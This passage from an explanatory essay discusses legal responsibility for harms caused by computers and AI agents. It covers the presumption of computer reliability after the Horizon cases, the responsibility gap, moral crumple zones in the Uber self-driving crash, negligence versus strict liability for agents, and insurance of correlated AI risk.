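People who defend the presumption point out that courts can't demand proof that every till and phone was working. The old rule might not have prevented Misra's conviction. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills, and a Post Office manager could have vouched for Horizon just as easily. The Post Office also had a duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence, and Misra might have been acquitted if it had met that duty.

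In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Littlewood, proposed a middle course. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose known bugs, error logs, audits and changes to the system. If these raised doubts, the party would have to prove that none of the problems affected the record. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform. It proposed to focus on evidence generated by software and exclude material such as digital photographs and text messages. When submissions closed that April, it had not committed to a particular replacement.

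A presumption that the machine was working properly is even less useful for a learned system, because such a system is expected to make some mistakes even when it is working properly. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in cases like the defendant's.

### Do learning machines leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The maker of a learning machine may be able to do neither. Matthias concluded that there are some harms for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.

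The argument that people aren't liable for errors they couldn't predict is stronger for a machine that keeps learning after its sale than for a hiring screener that stays fixed. But it fails in both cases, because people can know about a risk without being able to predict a particular error. The vendor can't tell which applicant its screener will wrongly reject, but it can measure how often this happens, and the employer chose to send automatic rejections anyway.

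Compensation doesn't require blame. A legislature can decide in advance that the manufacturer, the deployer or an insurer will pay, as the new directive does for injuries. This closes the gap in liability, but not in blame. If everyone took proper care and the crane still broke the worker's arm, he can be compensated even though perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines.

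The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that people who want someone to punish may pick the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish writes that this tends to be the human operator nearest to an automated system, who may have had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

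In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and wasn't designed to account for one crossing there. They also criticised Uber's safety management. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

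She was careless, but Uber had designed a job in which a person sat alone for hours waiting for a rare failure, and automation bias makes lapses in such jobs predictable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent this outcome. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and a company must answer for it. An employer that blames a recruiter should similarly expect a court to ask whether the recruiter had time to read the CVs.

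### Strict liability or negligence for autonomous agents

Legally, a software agent is a tool of whoever uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

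That is liability for negligence. An influential American test from 1947 calls it careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

Suppose a company's agents make ten serious errors a year, each costing an outsider €20,000. Human approval of risky actions would cost €50,000 a year and prevent five of them, saving €100,000. Preventing the other five would cost €150,000. Under either negligence or strict liability, a sensible company would pay for the first precaution but not the second. The outsiders bear the remaining €100,000 under negligence, whereas the company bears it under strict liability. If the agents earn the company only €70,000 a year after other costs, strict liability will lead it to stop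 using them, which is the right result because they do more harm than good.

To find negligence, a court also has to know which precautions were available and what they cost. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for agents, and an injured outsider can't see how the company configured them. This is a strong reason for strict liability where agents can do serious damage to strangers.

The best objection to strict liability for agents alone is that it could push the company back to using human staff even when they would do more harm. Suppose staff would make 15 such errors a year, most of them without negligence. The company would pay for few of those, but for every error by its agents. A legislature could remove this incentive by applying the same rule to both, at least for particularly dangerous activities.

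The Product Liability Directive falls between the two rules. The claimant needn't prove fault but must establish a defect, with the help of a presumption if necessary. An agent that competently carries out a reckless instruction may not be defective, and the victim must then claim against whoever gave the instruction. The deployer chooses an agent's tasks and permissions and is usually easier to find than the model's maker, so it would be sensible to let the victim claim from the deployer first. The deployer could then recover the money from the maker if the fault lay in the model.

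### Insuring the risk

Britain already has a similar rule for cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about software.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 employers each have a 1% chance of a €1 million claim every year. An insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and a year with more than 20 would occur less than once in 500 years. If all the employers use the same screener, one hidden fault could produce every claim at once. The average annual cost is still €10 million, but it now comes as a €1 billion loss about once a century, which could ruin the insurer.

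Some insurers have reacted by excluding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Before buying the screener, an employer should check whether its own policy covers claims about automated hiring, and whether the vendor has enough insurance or money to pay its share.
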